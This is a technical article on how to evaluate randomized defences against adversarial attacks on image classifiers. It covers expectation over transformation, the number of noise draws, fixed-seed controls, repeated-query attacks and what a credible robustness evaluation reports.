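A smoothing certificate holds no matter how well the attacker handles the noise. Most other stochastic layers have no certificate, and the main evidence for their robustness is that attacks have failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested random defences with attacks that average over the noise. Protection that disappears under such attacks can't make up for clean accuracy lost to prediction bias.

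### The gradient of an average

If the noise has the same distribution for every image, then

∇ₓE[f(x, ω)] = E[∇ₓf(x, ω)]

The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate it without a formula for the average output. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from T independent draws of the noise at each attack step.

The error of this estimate falls as 1/√T. Suppose one pixel's gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 across draws. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single draw gives the wrong sign 37% of the time. Averaging 10 draws lowers this to 15%, and averaging 100 lowers it to 0.04%.

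The attacker can average the losses of the draws or compute one loss from the averaged output. Däubener and Fischer note that the resulting gradients are the same for a loss that is linear in the outputs, but not for cross-entropy. For example, suppose the correct one of two classes has probability 0.01 in one draw and 0.6 in another. Averaging the two losses gives 71% of the weight to the draw that already misclassifies the image, while using the loss of the average probability gives that draw only 4%. An attack can therefore be weak even with a large T if its loss doesn't suit the way the defender combines draws.

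### Stochastic activation pruning under attack

Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning on CIFAR-10 with ten draws per step. Accuracy fell to 9% at a pixel limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is about 8/255. They also tested a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if the network misclassifies the altered image in all ten runs. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%, so for most images a single change caused misclassification in nearly every draw.

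Dhillon and colleagues had also used ten draws per step in their iterative attack, and they measured 76.7% accuracy at 4/255, which is almost the same size as 0.015. Differences between the networks are unlikely to explain a gap of 68 points. Athalye and colleagues first had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the defence divides by numbers very close to zero. They also ran their attack for 500 steps. The number of draws alone is therefore not enough to judge an attack's strength.

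Strictly, the identity above doesn't apply to this defence, because its pruning probabilities depend on the activations and therefore on the image. Averaging the gradients leaves out the image's effect on those probabilities, but the attack still worked.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated several such attacks with a single random draw per step. The other two defences in the table randomly alter the image before an ordinary network classifies it.

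| Defence | With EOT: steps × draws, success | Without EOT: steps × draws, success |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10, 100% | 500 × 1, 100% |
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30, 100% | 1,000 × 1, 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30, 100% | 200 × 1, 100% |

Taking a fresh random draw at every attack step already averages out part of the noise, and these defences were so weakly random that attacking them required no further averaging.

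Averaging over the noise requires fresh random draws during the attack. The original evaluation of random resizing used an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfitted to those patterns, and EOT reduced accuracy to 0%. An attack that keeps one draw throughout overfits in the same way, which probably explains why stronger attacks reduced accuracy less than weaker ones against classifiers with constrained trainable random weights.

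### How many draws the attacker needs

The number of draws needed depends on how much the gradients differ between draws. Suppose again that all gradients have the same length and every pair has similarity c. Moving along the mean of T gradients then achieves about

c / √(c + (1 − c)/T)

of the effect that an attacker who knew the defender's draw would have.

| Similarity c | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | No limit |
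|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 40% | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 13% | 20% | 22% |

With ten draws, the attacker gets nearly 90% of the achievable effect at c = 0.25 but less than 60% at c = 0.05. Evaluating every defence with the same number of draws T therefore favours the noisiest one.

Gao and colleagues found this dependence on the noise level in classifiers that take a majority vote over predictions on copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, they compared two attacks toward a chosen wrong class, each computing 1,000 gradients. The attack with 100 steps and ten noise draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for the attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. At σ = 0.25, PGD with more steps did well without EOT.

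Däubener and Fischer varied the number of noise draws, T, used to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with Gaussian noise on its last layer's weights. Accuracy under attack was 48.0% with one draw, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. The average cosine between the attack and the direction that would most reduce the defender's margin rose from 0.20 to 0.26 and then 0.27. Accuracy was still falling at ten draws, so 43.9% may overestimate the network's robustness.

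A similar pattern appeared in a network with noise before every convolution. According to *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, averaging ten draws at each step lowered the network's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws brought diminishing returns. This could mean that the attack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples that exist, or that the search was stuck for a reason that more draws can't fix, as with the exploding gradients in activation pruning.

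### How many draws the defender uses

Däubener and Fischer attacked each network with one gradient step averaged over 100 draws, then varied the number of draws averaged in the prediction. Using more draws barely lowered robust accuracy, even though it brings the prediction closer to the mean output that EOT attacks.

| Network and dataset | Clean, 1 draw | Clean, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
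|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, Fashion-MNIST | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Gaussian noise on the image, Fashion-MNIST | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.6, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

As the defender averaged more draws, clean accuracy rose by more than robust accuracy in all three networks, so the gap between them widened. With random weights, both accuracies rose, but the gap still grew from 34.5 to 37.8 points.

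Däubener and Fischer use a linear approximation to explain why robust accuracy stays stable. As the defender averages more draws, the angle between the attack and the defender's gradient shrinks, but so does the gradient's length. The two effects cancel, so the expected drop in the margin stays the same.

This explains the mean margin but not the share of correct predictions. Averaging removes errors on attacked images whose mean margin is still positive and adds errors on those whose mean margin is negative. These changes cancel if the test set has similar numbers of both kinds, which is plausible here because attacked accuracy was between 40% and 48%. A much weaker or stronger attack would shift the balance, as happened with Random Self-Ensemble: averaging helped against weak attacks and hurt against very strong ones.

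### When a network learns to ignore its noise

Gao and colleagues make a more general argument against random preprocessing. They call a classifier F invariant if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every draw of the random change t. The noise causes no errors in an invariant classifier, but it doesn't protect it either, since the defended and undefended classifiers are the same. Defenders train the network on randomly altered images to restore its clean accuracy, and this training moves it towards invariance.

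*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* proves a version of the trade-off for a one-dimensional problem. Inputs from two equally common classes are Gaussian with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1. The attacker can move an input by up to 1, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The table combines accuracies from the paper's appendix with the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, the usual definition of robust accuracy.

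| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct predictions that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, old decision boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, boundary moved to suit it | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| As above, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correct predictions that survive the attack. By that measure, the noise adds protection, which retraining and voting then remove. The noise adds no protection at any stage under the usual measure. It only causes the classifier to get some inputs wrong before the attack begins, which narrows the gap between accuracy before and after the attack.

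Whether noise helps depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker can move inputs by 1.5, robust accuracy in the usual sense is 30.9% without noise, 39.1% with noise and the old boundary, and 36.2% with noise and the boundary moved by retraining. Noise therefore helps, though retraining removes part of the benefit. If the attacker can move inputs by only 0.5, the figures are 69.1%, 60.9% and 63.8%, so noise lowers robust accuracy and retraining recovers some of the loss.

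The example also leaves out the main reason that noise hinders gradient attacks, because in one dimension the attacker always knows which way to push, whatever the noise draw. It doesn't contain prediction bias either. The noise has a known mean of 1 and enters a linear score, so moving the boundary by 1 cancels that mean.

### What fine-tuning did to protection

Gao and colleagues tested two defences on a 34-layer residual network with 96.9% clean accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One defence combined up to six random operations, such as blurring, swirling and quantizing the image. The other added Gaussian noise with σ between 0.10 and 0.50. For each defence, they attacked the defended network, fine-tuned the network on images altered by the defence and repeated the same attack. Every prediction was a majority vote over 500 random draws.

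With the random operations, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before fine-tuning and succeeded much more often afterwards.

These results show that the apparent protection faded, but they don't establish how much of it was real. The attacks ran for 200 steps with one draw per gradient. Fine-tuning probably made the gradients of different draws more alike, so a single draw would have guided the same attack better. A stronger attack might have succeeded against the original network too. A network that has never seen strong noise may also give the same class to nearly every noisy image, as Mohapatra and colleagues found with smoothing. Such a network is hard to steer towards another class, but its predictions are of little use to the defender.

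### From preprocessing to stochastic layers

The extreme case carries over directly. If a network with stochastic layers computes the same function on every draw, the attacker effectively knows the defender's network. Short of that extreme, insensitivity to noise on clean images doesn't guarantee that the gradients agree. Consider an image with two pixels and the score

f(x, ω) = x₁ + ωx₂

where ω is +3 or −3 with equal chance and a positive score is correct. At x = (1, 0), the score is 1 on both draws. But the gradients are (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine similarity is −0.8, so a small step that lowers the score on one draw raises it on the other.

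This disagreement between gradients does little to help the defender. An attacker needs a change of length 1 to fool both draws, and that change also fools the network at mean noise. A change of length 0.32 is enough to fool one of the two draws, so the noise gives the attacker a 50% chance of success with a change that cannot fool the network at mean noise.

Training with noise can also make a network more robust in a way that doesn't depend on the noise being unpredictable. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* found almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network had seen the noise during training. This result and Gao and colleagues' seemingly opposite one can both be true, because training with noise reduces the protection that comes from differences between draws but may also flatten the network's response to small changes in the image.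 The flatter response would remain if the defender removed the randomness.

The argument therefore only partly applies to stochastic layers. Gao and colleagues showed that a standard attack could break activation pruning, but they didn't fine-tune that network, so the trade-off they measured concerns preprocessing alone. An equivalent test for a stochastic layer would measure clean accuracy, gradient similarity and accuracy under EOT throughout training.

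### Deterministic controls

A defender can keep the noise but make it predictable by using the same random draws for every image. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues did this in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) by resetting the random seed before each prediction. They then ran PGD on the random and fixed versions of three CIFAR-10 defences.

The two versions of randomized smoothing had the same robust accuracy once each prediction combined about five noisy copies of the image. Another defence adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model, a network that scores how typical an image is. Its two versions had nearly identical results even with one copy. The measured robustness of these defences apparently came from averaging and refinement rather than from unpredictability.

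The exception was DiffPure, a purification defence that uses a diffusion model. It had 88% accuracy with random noise and 67% with one fixed seed. When the defence alternated between two seeds, accuracy was 83%, and with three it matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the purification itself. The result with three seeds suggests that the attack was weak. An attacker could average exactly over three known noise patterns, so a defence that cycles through them shouldn't be as hard to attack as one that keeps drawing fresh noise. The 21-point gap between random noise and one fixed seed is better explained by the attack's failure to average over the noise than by real protection.

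A fixed version is a particularly useful control for studying stochastic layers, because the average of K fixed draws has nearly the same prediction bias as the average of K fresh ones. If the two versions are equally robust, the unpredictability of the noise did not contribute to robustness. Another control is the network with its noise held at its mean, as long as it still classifies sensibly. If that network is just as robust, the defender can turn the noise off and avoid the bias altogether.

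Deterministic versions also allow a brute-force check on the attack. The evaluator picks a slice of one to six dimensions through the space of images, searches it on a grid and runs PGD within the same slice. Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only a layer's largest activations. They found that the defence made adversarial examples harder to find by gradient without removing them. Of the vulnerable images that any of the searches found, the grid found 95% and a single PGD run found 63%. On an undefended network, a single PGD run found 92%.

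*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless the defence relies on it in a principled way. A fixed-draw control directly tests whether this holds for a particular network.

### Repeated tries

If the defender redraws the noise for every query, an attacker can submit the same image again and hope for a better draw. With a 10% chance of an error per draw, the chance of at least one error in ten tries is

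1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

An attacker can resubmit the same image to a stochastic classifier, because the noise may change the prediction on a later attempt. This requires no gradients, only a way to tell when an attempt has worked. Resubmitting doesn't help against a deterministic network, which gives the same output for the same image every time.

The calculation applies to one image, so the evaluator has to measure each image's error probability separately. If the average error on a test set is 10%, every image might fail in 10% of draws, or a tenth of the images might always fail and the rest never. Ten tries would raise the error to 65% in the first case and leave it at 10% in the second.

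Repeated draws can also produce errors on clean images. In the earlier example of an image with a mean margin of 0.7, single draws were wrong 8.1% of the time, so ten draws would include at least one error 57% of the time.

Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 copies of each unaltered CIFAR-10 test image with Gaussian noise added, then grouped the results into majority votes of various sizes. As the number of tries grew, the random classifier's accuracy fell below that of the version with fixed noise, even when each vote combined 100 copies.

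Taking a majority vote over more draws reduces the problem on images where the correct class usually wins. If a single draw is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of 11 draws is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of at least one wrong vote in ten tries is only about 0.3%. But each query then takes 11 times as much computation, and images close to an even split remain vulnerable.

A defender could instead compute the seed from the image, so that resubmitting an identical file gives the same draw. An attacker could still get new draws by changing one pixel imperceptibly each time. Using the same fixed draws for all images prevents this, but a white-box attacker then knows exactly which network to attack.

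### Can randomness help in principle?

Suppose two classifiers label an image correctly, and an attacker can alter the image to fool either one but not both at once. Each classifier alone has 0% robust accuracy on this image, but choosing between them at random gives 50% if the attacker gets only one try. In *Randomization Matters* (2020), Pinot and colleagues used game theory to argue for mixtures of classifiers on similar grounds. Random switching between trained blocks is a practical defence of the same type.

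Choosing randomly between two classifiers doesn't help if one change to the input fools both. Even if each change fools only one, repeated tries remove nearly all the benefit, since ten tries fool a 50% mixture at least once 99.9% of the time. A mixture can outperform both of its members without outperforming every deterministic classifier. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia et al., 2023) showed that for any randomized binary classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well.

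Let h(x) be the probability that a draw gives class 1, and let the deterministic classifier D output class 1 whenever h(x) is above a threshold t.

1. Take an image of class 1, and let a be the lowest value of h that the attacker can reach. The attack beats the random classifier with probability 1 − a.
2. The attack beats D if t is at least a. If t is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, this also has probability 1 − a.
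3. The same reasoning applies to class 0, with the highest value of h that the attacker can reach.
4. Averaged over thresholds, D therefore has the same robust accuracy as the random classifier, so at least one threshold does as well or better.

The random classifier's clean accuracy is also the average of the clean accuracies at fixed thresholds, taken over the same distribution of thresholds. So for any fixed weighting of clean and robust accuracy, some threshold gives a weighted total at least as high as the random classifier's.

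With a threshold below ½, D answers class 1 if either classifier in the two-member mixture does. If the attacker can fool exactly one member on every image, D classifies all class 1 images correctly and all class 0 images incorrectly. When 60% of images belong to class 1, D has 60% robust accuracy and the mixture has 50%.

The best threshold need not be ½, so an ordinary majority vote may do worse than single draws. Moving the threshold can also correct a prediction bias that favours one class on most images. However, the defender usually has to estimate h from draws, and keeping those draws fixed only approximates D. With more than two classes, a single threshold no longer determines the predicted class, so the argument doesn't carry over directly.

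### What a credible evaluation reports

Hill and colleagues observed that researchers usually judged success against random defences with either one draw or as many as the attack used, typically about 10 to 30. A result is easier to interpret if the evaluator reports the following:

- **Draws per gradient step.** The evaluator states T, the number of steps and whether each step uses fresh draws. Two attacks with the same total number of gradients can differ in strength, so the total alone is not enough.
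- **Convergence in T.** Accuracy at 1, 10 and 100 draws, for example, shows whether the attack is still improving. If it is, the lowest figure is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The evaluator also varies the number of steps and the loss, since a faulty attack can level off early.
- **The prediction rule.** The attack's loss should suit the defender's rule, and the evaluator should judge the final image on new draws. Clean accuracy has to come from the same rule.
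- **Repeated tries.** If p is the share of draws that classify an attacked image correctly, accuracy after N tries with single draws is the mean of pᴺ over images. For a defence that combines draws, p is the share of complete predictions that are correct.
- **A deterministic control.** The evaluator attacks the same trained weights with fixed draws and, where it makes sense, with the noise at its mean. Reporting clean and robust accuracy for each version separates the effect of the noise itself from the effect of its unpredictability.
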